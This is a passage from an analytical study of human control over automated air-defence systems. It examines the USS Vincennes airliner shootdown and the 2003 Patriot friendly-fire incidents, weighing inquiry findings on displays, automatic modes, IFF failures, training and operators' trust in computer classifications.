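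Fogarty concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred on the data link. This does not rule out Rogers's account, though the two seem to conflict. Fogarty had looked for two aircraft sharing the number 4131 at the same time and found none. Rogers's account involves the other number, 4474, which denoted first one aircraft and then another.

Dotterway also tried to support the theory statistically. She took 18 altitudes that crew members had recalled and excluded seven that roughly matched the tapes and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine altitudes fell over time, with a correlation of −0.84, compared with −0.49 for all 18. Adding the reading from the distant track strengthened the correlation to −0.90. She concluded that eight men had been seeing the A-6's data and that their errors were too consistent for stress to explain.

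This argument is weak. The airliner was climbing, so removing every recollection that agreed with its climb was bound to leave a steeper descent. Men who all imagined a diving F-14 would also have produced a falling line, so the correlation is not evidence for Dotterway's theory over the one she rejects. One of her nine points is the 12,000 feet recalled by the operator on the military distress frequency, who broadcast the airliner's correct altitude in that same minute. Three more are the suspect figure of 7,800 feet.

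Track 4474, the distant track, also vanished from the system too early for the coordinator to have read the falling altitudes from it. It disappeared 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by 0653:45 at the latest. The coordinator said that he reported a falling altitude at 11, 10 and 9 miles, all of which came later.

Several links in this explanation remain unproved. Nobody recorded the internal circuits, so the only source for the captain's question is his own account, which he gave at least two years later and had a personal interest in. The published inquiry contains no testimony from the man who selected 4474, and Dotterway conceded that it was unclear whether the man had told anyone what he saw. He looked for only five seconds, and the console showed an altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. The confusion may well have produced one wrong answer that first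 suggested a dive, but it is unlikely to have produced the stream of reports in the last half minute.

If the account is even partly true, the machine got every measurement right but contributed to the error by changing the number the crew used for an aircraft without alerting them. One later writer called the coincidence a freak occurrence. In *Machine Failing*, a study that traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy software, Ding (2024) counters that engineers already knew about this kind of risk, citing his interview with Nancy Roberts, Dotterway's thesis adviser.

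### Altitude on the displays

Officers who relied on the large screens saw the F-14 label without the altitude that contradicted it. The small consoles showed altitude as a single figure, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier figure and compare the two. This was hard to do while following several tracks in a gun battle.

Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued in the mid-1970s for an indicator showing how fast a track's altitude was changing. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. In a 2023 interview with Ding, Jaffe recalled screaming at his boss that RCA should either listen to his combat experience or fire him. By his account, the Navy had little part in the design. RCA sent a specification, and naval officers came back for one meeting of a few hours. The officers who advised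 the company were senior project managers who had not operated such systems.

Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had sensible objections. Space on the display was limited, and more data might overwhelm the operator. The radar beam was also tall enough to make a calculation of climb or descent imprecise. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

The objection about the beam is weak in this case because the altitude on the consoles came from the airliner's own transponder, according to the U.S. Department of Defense timeline. That altitude was rising by more than 1,000 feet a minute, so even a crude up-or-down arrow would have been right. The radar's altitude was rising too, which matters because a commander might hesitate to trust an altitude that a possible enemy was transmitting.

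Crowe and Fogarty both wanted the displays changed, even though they judged that Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe saw a mock-up of the system with Defense Secretary Carlucci and came away thinking that a captain should not have to shift his attention between displays to find vital data. He suggested marking each track as ascending or descending, which is close to what Jaffe says he had asked for more than ten years earlier.

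The psychologist Richard Pew testified to Congress in 1988 for the American Psychological Association. He said that designers decide what to automate when they settle a system's basic architecture, and that they needed better methods at that stage for predicting how people would perform as part of the system. Changing the division of work between people and machines is expensive by the time a crew trains on the finished equipment.

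Testing might have exposed the problem, but the Navy's tests were undemanding. Three weeks after the shootdown, Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported on research they had done before it. They found that crews in the Aegis trials could often deduce the general direction, timing and type of the test threats, so the trials showed little about how a crew would cope with an unexpected aircraft of unknown type.

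The display's design explains well why an error went uncorrected once someone had made it. Rogers did not normally use his own small console, because he thought the operators were better trained to read it. He had his large screen set to follow the boats, and nothing on it would have contradicted a spoken report of a dive. The design does not explain the first error as well. A missing trend arrow might leave a man unsure whether 12,000 feet was higher than the last reading, but it would not make him read 12,000 as 9,000.

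### Research and training after the shootdown

Fogarty recommended a study of stress in the crews of highly computerised ships, including whether the Navy should draw up a psychological profile for those crews. Crist wanted battle simulations that measured how people performed at peak load. The Navy later set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Dotterway thought that the inquiry had overrated the role of stress, and that a fuller diagnosis would help the Navy direct its resources at the real problem.

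In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty also recommended a change in training that bears more directly on the mistake. In live missile exercises, some of the drones flying towards a ship would behave like airliners and transmit the proper IFF codes, while others close by would play attackers. Such an exercise could measure how often a crew fires on a harmless aircraft.

In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the Vincennes crew got a little practice at picking out threatening aircraft from the normal traffic near an American air base. But the ship deployed early, so it missed two of the exercises that ships normally completed before joining the force in the Gulf.

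### The dispute over Captain Rogers's conduct

Some of Rogers's fellow officers thought that explanations based on stress and displays understated his responsibility, because he had created the conditions in which his crew failed. Cox writes that the Vincennes had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser", partly for her technology and partly for how aggressively Rogers handled her. Rogers had repeatedly lobbied Rear Admiral Less for a more active role than air defence. On the morning of the shootdown, before he went after the boats, he had taken the ship 50 miles from her assigned station towards the Strait of Hormuz, and the destroyer squadron's commander had countermanded the move. Footage from a Navy camera team aboard shows confusion and cheering among the crew.

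Commander Carlson of the Sides, who had judged the aircraft harmless, was among the critics. In a 1989 letter to the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, he recalled wondering aloud "in disbelief" when the Vincennes announced that it would fire. He also criticised himself for not thinking to press for another look at the aircraft's IFF replies. Doing so, he wrote, might have given him the information in time to try to dissuade Rogers.

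David Evans made a fuller case against Rogers in *Proceedings* in 1993. As Ding summarises this line of criticism, the captain's pursuit of the gunboats helped create the time pressure he later cited in his defence. A 1992 *Newsweek* investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles criticised the ship's readiness. It quoted an officer who said that the man directing the ship's tactics was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold self-stick notes.

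In his defence, Rogers told U.S. Department of Defense investigators that he had been ready to break off, and changed his mind only when the boats turned towards his ships. They were faster and more manoeuvrable than the Vincennes, and a massed attack could have raked her with rockets and gunfire. Before he opened fire, Less's headquarters asked him to verify that the boats were not leaving, and the crew replied that they were closing. Less then gave him permission to fire but, according to Cox, did not know that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters.

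Rogers told Dotterway that Senator John Glenn had summed up his position on the airliner well. Glenn had repeated Crowe's list of six problems that a captain in Rogers's place could neither control nor discount. But the first problem was the battle with the boats, and critics argue that Rogers did have some control over that. He could not have known that an airliner would fly over the fight, but he knew that the airfield was nearby and that civil air routes crossed the area.

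The critics seem to be right about the cause of the pressure. If the ship had stayed on station, Rogers would probably have had more attention to spare for the aircraft, and the ship would not have been heeling over in a hard turn while his crew tried to identify it. But this does not explain the altitude error, since plenty of men in the same room read the figure correctly. It also does not settle whether Rogers acted reasonably on what he was told in the last minute. Someone can think he was reckless towards the boats and still accept that he believed an F-14 was diving on his ship.

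### Whom the crew trusted

The Vincennes case shows two of the four ways human approval can fail. People misread correct machine data, and their superiors treated a colleague's guess as if the system had produced it. If Rogers's account of the track numbers is true, someone also made a smaller error of the kind that destroyed the F/A-18 in Iraq, by giving an order without noticing that the machine had changed what it would do. The evidence for that is incomplete. Nobody on the ship accepted a wrong machine classification, because Aegis never classified the airliner as a fighter or hostile.

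The senior air-warfare officer in the combat centre trusted his shipmates and did not check the machine, so "deference to automation" describes the event poorly.

Trust in automation did play a part elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry found that Less agreed to the engagement partly because of his confidence in Aegis, and Carlson kept his doubts to himself for a similar reason. But Less received the crew's mistaken account of what the radar showed. The F-14 label rested on one man's reading of one reply, yet it gained authority in much the same way. Crist wrote that once the identification supervisor had announced the military code and the crew had entered the aircraft as an F-14, they had a "positive, authoritative identification".

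After the misidentification, the senior air-warfare officer, the captain and Less each had a chance to stop the firing. All three depended on what the same few operators said, so they were not independent checks. Another approving officer on the same voice circuit would have added little. If the large screen had shown the aircraft's altitude, the captain could have read it without relying on the coordinator.

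## The Patriot engagements of March and April 2003

The error in the Patriot incidents of 2003 began with the display, whereas on the Vincennes a better display could have corrected the crew. Over eleven days, Patriot batteries in Kuwait and Iraq treated three allied aircraft as enemies. They shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, and the pilot of the third aircraft, a US Air Force F-16, fired on the battery first.

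The evidence is thinner than for the Vincennes. The Royal Air Force board that investigated the Tornado had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage. But the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working data recorders, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with one of that battalion's batteries, based his account of the shootdown on unnamed sources. The Army's boards of inquiry wrote classified reports, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes parts of them. US Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary about the F/A-18 shootdown.

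### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March the pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, apparently coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

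Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available around the world. Because these types fly in different ways, the criteria had to be loose, which made aircraft more likely to meet them too. An aircraft coming in to land loses height steadily, and this one was also flying towards the radar. The Ministry of Defence board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

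A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. It considered the most likely explanation to be a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and the board ruled out that he had turned the equipment off. There were procedures for an aircraft without IFF, but the crew could have used them only if they knew their IFF had failed.

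The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board tentatively linked this to the battery's missing communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which may have made it harder to get the codes.

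Because of the missing equipment, the crew also lacked the wider air picture. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis, McCarthy (2013) concluded that Mode 4 was the battery's only means of identifying the aircraft. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. With a data link, the crew might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft. The battery's own interrogator may have shown the other Tornado as friendly, but this is not in the ministry's summary.

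The crew's IFF query was therefore a poor check on the computer. The lack of a reply had already contributed to the classification, and because the transponder was not working, a second query was bound to go unanswered too. A useful check would have needed a different source, such as a Mode 1 query or the battalion's air picture. The crew could in principle have asked the neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to headquarters. The ministry's summary does not mention whether they tried.

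Accounts of the time available differ widely:

- The board gave the crew about one minute to decide whether to fire.
- The Cove's article puts three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. This is compatible with the board's figure if the other two minutes include the repeated query and the interceptor's flight.
- In his 2007 report, Hawley gave less than ten seconds. He mentioned it in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, though Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

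The board's figure is probably the best, since it had statements from British and American witnesses and was investigating this one event.

It is less clear which mode the battery was in. The board wrote that the crew decided to launch and did so, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to rely on automatic mode, and says the batteries stayed in it after the Tornado's loss. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew's decision may have been to let the launch go ahead.

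The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, without the crew having to identify it themselves. But their training had stressed speed and trust in the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. Flight International (2004) described the operators as newly trained and the ministry described them as fully trained, which could both be true.

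Waiting would also have been dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been homing in on the crew's radar, and a minute's delay could have let it through. The board criticised the rules of engagement for allowing the crew to fire in self-defence, but did not criticise the crew for following them. According to The Cove's article, the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which permits fire only at targets identified as hostile. That order did not protect the Tornado once the computer had classified it as a missile.

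The two governments emphasized different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and five of the others concerned Patriot or its crew.

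Later accounts contradict some early claims about the Tornado. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the aircraft had missed the zone for friendly aircraft returning to Kuwait. The board found that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights, but that the procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. Riggs's sources said the radar had shown a cruise missile, but the British inquiry and Hawley both say it showed an anti-radiation missile.

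The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado, killing its crew, accepted the computer's wrong classification of the aircraft. But they had only one source of identification, so even sceptical operators would have had little evidence for overruling the computer. Their best option was to wait, at some risk to themselves.

### The F-16

A day later, a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on to an American F-16 heading to a mission near Baghdad. In a lock-on, a radar follows one aircraft closely enough to guide a missile to it, so a pilot who detects one has reason to expect a launch. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Central Command reported no American casualties, according to Fox News.

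Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery operating automatically while they took cover, and that the radar mistook the F-16 for an enemy. On this account, nobody was at the console to query the track, compare it with other information or stop a launch. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the automated engagement mode was a possible cause, because in that mode the radar may lock on without operator action. The newspaper's *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock-on as preparation for firing, but it is unknown whether the battery would have fired.

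The pilot's equipment had correctly detected a missile radar locking on, but the warning did not show whose radar it was. Coyle thought the pilot might well have taken it for an Iraqi radar and that he "did the right thing". The Air Force also maintained that he did not know he was firing at a Patriot.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army* quotes a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, in which other pilots locked on by Patriot radars manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and called airborne controllers to make the battery break its lock. Such a call might have told the F-16 pilot what he was facing, but he may not have thought he had time to make it. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic about the strike, remarking that the Patriots now had one radar fewer to target aircraft with. His remark is good evidence of how pilots felt about the batteries,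 but not of what the pilot who fired knew.

None of the four kinds of failure fits the battery's part in this incident. The crew had removed the human check in advance by leaving the system to run on its own, so they were not there to accept a wrong classification or misread a display. The pilot's mistake was closer to that of the Vincennes crew, because he had accurate data from his instruments and drew the wrong conclusion about whose radar it was. He had better grounds for his conclusion than they did, since an enemy radar would have produced much the same warning.

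Lieutenant Nathan White, the F/A-18's pilot, died nine days after the F-16 incident. According to Government Executive, the Army used a lessons-learned briefing after the war to urge Patriot crews to operate the systems manually and make every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units".

### False missile tracks

Soldiers in the 5th Battalion of the 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which shot down White's aircraft, had seen false missile tracks before the invasion began. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

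The radar sometimes showed a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, but more often it produced a false track, for an object that did not exist. The battalion reported the problem to higher command every day, and its commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem before the invasion, but according to an Army report made public by mistake, nobody passed its experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

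Hawley attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference between radars. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a way this could happen when two Patriot radars operate close together.

1. Both radars send out pulses, and both sets of pulses bounce off the same aircraft.
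2. The first radar receives an echo of its own pulse and works out the aircraft's distance from the delay.
3. It then receives an echo of the second radar's pulse, slightly later, and treats it as another echo of its own.
4. Since a longer delay means a greater distance, the computer places a second object beyond the aircraft on the same line of sight.

In Postol's example the extra delay is 0.1 milliseconds, in which time radio waves travel 30 kilometres. A radar halves that distance because its pulses go out and back, so the false object appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. It also appears higher than the aircraft because the radar's line of sight slopes upward. With certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, its apparent height, speed and rate of descent can closely match those of a ballistic missile.

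Postol called this a guess. It fits Hawley's later account of the cause, and it explains why the problem got worse when the Army put many similar radars close together in Kuwait, where some crews saw such tracks for the first time. Nobody has published data that would confirm it for the night of 2 April.

### The F/A-18

White and another F/A-18 pilot were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after bombing Baghdad. Their route crossed the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to the city where intelligence officers expected Iraq to fire missiles with chemical warheads. According to CNA (2018), formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, an American E-3 radar aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown, and its computer did not match its tracks with the E-3's correctly identified ones.

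According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which then designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. Because these reports agreed, soldiers at all three posts became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

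Agreement between two batteries and a command post is good confirmation only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake together. Here they used the same software and the same kind of radar, and the command post relied partly on data from the batteries. If Postol is right, one radar's pulses could also have caused the other's false target. But each radar would place its false object on its own line of sight, so the two objects would not normally coincide, and something else must explain why both batteries seemed to detect the same missile.

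After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the launchers kept on standby to get a second look at targets. Under this measure, a launch required the computer to select a target and a launcher to be ready, and people controlled only the launcher's readiness. While the launchers stayed on standby, the crew could study a track for as long as time allowed. Once somebody made them ready, the computer would fire at any target it had already selected.

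The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In ordinary speech, this means to prepare and wait for a separate order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot that, in this mode, ready launchers would fire without another order. The director had to take a second look before giving his order, but he seems to have thought he could still do so afterwards.

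Other accounts differ on what Patriot misidentified as a missile and how the launch happened. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the passage about the order from Central Command's summary.

| Account | What Patriot treated as a missile | The command post's order | How the launch followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | White's aircraft | Launch two missiles | On that order |
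| NBC News | White's aircraft | Go to "launch status" | Not explained |
| Riggs | White's aircraft | Bring launchers to "operate" | Automatically |
| CNA | The leading F/A-18 | Switch to "operate" mode | Automatically, within a few seconds |
| Hawley | Nothing real: a false track | Bring launchers to "ready" | Automatically |

The accounts differ less about the order than they appear to. The Post's version is probably a loose paraphrase of the sentence NBC quoted, in which the command post ordered a change of status and two missiles were launched. The other three accounts describe an automatic launch. CNA's is the most telling, because a year later CNA wrote that the operator had approved a recommendation to fire. Its earlier, more detailed account agrees with Hawley that the order concerned the launchers' status.

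The disagreement over the track is harder to settle. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he wrote that it had reported a missile where there was none. Postol's mechanism could reconcile the two accounts, since the computer would have placed an echo from the aircraft somewhere else.

Which account is right determines what the crew could have found out. An operator could press a tab to see more data on a track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. If the computer had mislabeled the jet itself, a glance at the speed should have exposed the error, but if the track was false, its speed might have looked right for a missile. CNA faults the operator for giving the order without examining this data, and for not following the information on the two jets beforehand. Riggs's sources said that the missiles were leaving before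 anyone could check.

A second battery's experience the same night suggests that checking could work. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, was tracking the other F/A-18 as unknown when the aircraft's symbol changed to that of a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but held fire while they studied the flight data, and the aircraft survived. Alpha was further back and had more time. Its officers must also have been able to hold fire, because studying the data would not have delayed the launch if the launchers had been ready and the battery in automatic mode.

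The next day, Echo Battery, which had fired on White, saw fifteen tracks displayed as ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

These incidents supply some of the missing information about how often crews reject wrong assessments. Riggs wrote of hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were at least 200 and only one led to a launch, crews acted on no more than 0.5% of them. That figure is misleading, because a crew can be good at rejecting familiar errors and still have little chance of catching a convincing one. Crews may have rejected many of the tracks because they resembled false ones seen before, and some tracks probably never threatened anything a battery was defending. According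 to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April looked unlike any earlier false one. It had a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on Echo's own position and apparent confirmation from other batteries.

### How the interceptors found White's aircraft

A Patriot interceptor could hit the F/A-18 even if the computer had aimed it at a missile that did not exist. The PAC-3, the newest type, destroys its target by colliding with it and relies on its own seeker for the last part of the flight. On Hawley's account, there was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

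White saw the launches as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and reported them by radio. Navy officials told his father that White tried to evade the missiles, which destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. Echo's screens showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and the crew celebrated. Hawley has never believed that they knew for certain at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

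### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. The board held that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. He believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do, under commanders who shared their exaggerated belief in the system's reliability.

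Hawley's objection seems right about the moment the board chose. To abort in time, the director would have had to realise, probably within seconds, that his order had caused an unintended launch and that the target was false. His own screens and two batteries indicated that the missile was real. The case against his earlier actions is stronger. If CNA is right that he had information on the two jets and did not look at it, he missed a check he could have made before giving the order. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, though its summary did not explain how.

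Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. Its commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings before their release, but a spokeswoman told the Post she did not know the outcome. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

Besides the unnoticed machine setting, the F/A-18 case involved the same error as the Tornado case. The director must have believed the computer's report, since he would otherwise have had no reason to ready the launchers. But he may have believed it only enough to prepare for an attack. The standby measure turned that tentative judgment into a launch, though commanders had introduced it to do nearly the opposite.

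After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. The controllers had a wider view of the air traffic, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The new rule would have stopped justified engagements as well as mistaken ones. It was never tested against a ballistic missile, because Iraq had already fired its last one of the campaign.

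## What later studies found wrong with Patriot operations

The Air Force's order kept Patriot crews from firing. Later researchers tried to explain how the Army had come to use the system in a way that endangered friendly aircraft. They studied the decades before the war, when the Army and its contractors designed Patriot, tested it and trained its crews.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US defense secretary, studied Patriot from August 2003 to June 2004. It heard from Army and Air Force investigators, Central Command and Raytheon. The full report is classified, and the public summary of a few pages gives no data on individual engagements. The task force called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, destroying eight and probably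 the ninth. It was more tentative about the friendly-fire incidents, for which it often had "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

The Army Research Laboratory began its study in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. Hawley and his team, including the researcher Anna Mares, spent that summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, so the team did not reconstruct the crews' actions again. He had already complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation", and the team's conclusions matched that complaint closely, which makes them less persuasive as independent confirmation. The team also started from the two shootdowns, so it could not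 measure how often crews with the same training had rejected false tracks.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding compared the Patriot incidents with the Vincennes shootdown, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, and the 2021 airlift from Kabul. He wanted to know whether the way armed forces buy software explains accidents better than existing theories do. His Patriot case relies heavily on Hawley's work and the task force's summary, so agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

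### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

Hawley traces the problem to Patriot's automatic mode. According to the contractor's engineer, the mode's control logic came from Safeguard. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit, but Patriot shares its airspace with them. The only evidence that the logic came from Safeguard is one conversation, but Hawley's objection to the automatic mode would hold wherever the logic came from.

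Hawley recalls that Patriot got its automatic mode because the logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War battles. Some people in the Army wanted automatic operation to be the normal way to fight. Hawley worked on studies that supported the opposite view, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles. Soldiers reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army was very pleased with the system. It then shortened crews' training and staffed the consoles with less experienced soldiers.

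In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper that warned against this course. He says a specialist from the Army's inquiry told him twelve years later that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, and the paper was unpublished at the time. However, his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (1994) addressed the same subject for the Army nine years before the shootdowns. He concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very poor at predicting when they will occur or how many there will be.

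### How many hostile labels were wrong

Safeguard and Patriot also differ in how likely a hostile label is to be correct, which depends on both the quality of the computer and the number of friendly objects in the sky. The Defense Science Board task force noted that the nine Iraqi missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) in 30 days. It called this a ratio of 4,000 to 1, though its figures give about 4,560 to 1.

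The share of hostile labels that are wrong is:

(F × f) / (F × f + H × d)

Here F is the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that the computer labels one of them hostile, H the number of real missiles, and d the chance that it labels a real missile hostile. If d is 1, so that the computer never misses a missile, and f is 0.1%, it produces 9 correct hostile labels and 41 false ones. That makes 82% of its hostile labels wrong, even though it labels 99.9% of friendly sorties correctly.

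| False-label rate per sortie | False labels | Correct labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 200 | 205 | 9 | 96% |

These false-label rates are invented, because nobody has published the real one. The example assumes that every sortie passed within view of a Patriot radar and gave the computer exactly one chance to mislabel the aircraft, but many sorties probably passed several of the 60 or so batteries, and others may have passed none. If every battery had observed every sortie, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, which fits the task force's remark that the possible number was "in the millions". The example also ignores false tracks caused by interference, whose number may depend more on the spacing of the radars than on the number of aircraft flying.

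An operator in the 0.1% case who knows only that the computer has labelled a track hostile should put the chance of a real missile at 18%. To be 95% sure, he would need further evidence that is about 87 times as likely if the track is a missile as if it is an aircraft. A second unanswered IFF query, like the one to the Tornado, adds almost no evidence.

The published error rates for Patriot count firings rather than how the system labelled targets, and they differ because only one includes the F-16 incident. Hawley counts every time a US battery fired and gives two wrongful engagements out of 11, or 18%. Ding gives three out of 12, or 25%, a figure taken from the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre's figure adds the F-16 incident to both numbers, although in that case the Patriot only locked on and the F-16 fired. The task force also counted three incidents but calculated no rate. Two out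 of 11 is the better figure for wrongful firings, but with so few engagements it is a rough guide to the underlying risk, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

The two labels involved in the 11 engagements also differed in accuracy. Ten engagements were against tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of those tracks were real ballistic missiles. The only track labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

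Comparing the number of firings with the number of false labels makes it harder to believe that the crews trusted the computer absolutely. If it had produced 41 false labels and crews had accepted every one, they would have fired on far more than two aircraft. Riggs's reports make it unlikely that false labels were rare, so something probably stopped most of them from leading to a launch.

### Defects that the Army already knew about

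The Defense Science Board task force wrote that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode, had "performed very poorly". Its members were not surprised, because Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises. They remained "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

An Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in 2003 helps explain the failures. In earlier tests and exercises in the region, so many radars had queried the aircraft that their transponders became overloaded and could not answer. Each extra Patriot battery adds queries, so a large deployment could make its own identification problem worse. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of testing, said that joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe by the early 1990s. In 1995 he had reported that the services' systems used different message formats and methods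 of matching tracks.

The task force found that this last problem had persisted. The links and software for Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft to share and match their tracks were "simply not there", though people tended to assume that the systems did this routinely. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion was weak.

According to Hawley, the Army had also seen Patriot misclassify aircraft in a series of operational tests, but developers did not fully fix the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

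Hawley includes his own profession in this criticism. After an officer asked how 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot had missed these problems, his team reviewed the old assessments. They found that the specialists had concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and relied on questionnaires. As Patriot became more automated, they kept evaluating it as though people still operated it by hand. When tests revealed problems with operators' performance, officials tended to call them a training matter to deal with later, but in most cases never dealt with them.

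The Army's rules made it easy to neglect poor training. If a test exposed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it before the equipment could go to units. If a test exposed poor training, the evaluators could only notify the commands responsible for training, which did not have to reply.

### Trust, drills and vigilance

The Army's classified inquiry, in passages that Hawley quotes, criticised crews' training for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine until they were fast, and units certified them as ready for doing it well. The organisation's motto, in effect, was "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army often assigned inexperienced soldiers to the most important consoles. According to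 the briefing reported by Government Executive, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened the officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) described a "Catch-22" in the operator's job. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. That person has to understand the task at least as well as someone who does it by hand, but gets much less practice.

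They also defined "positive human control", which official policy had long required without saying clearly what it meant. Under their definition, the decision to fire or hold fire must come from conscious problem-solving, not from merely going along with the system's recommendation. By 2017 Hawley had concluded that, in practice, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic.

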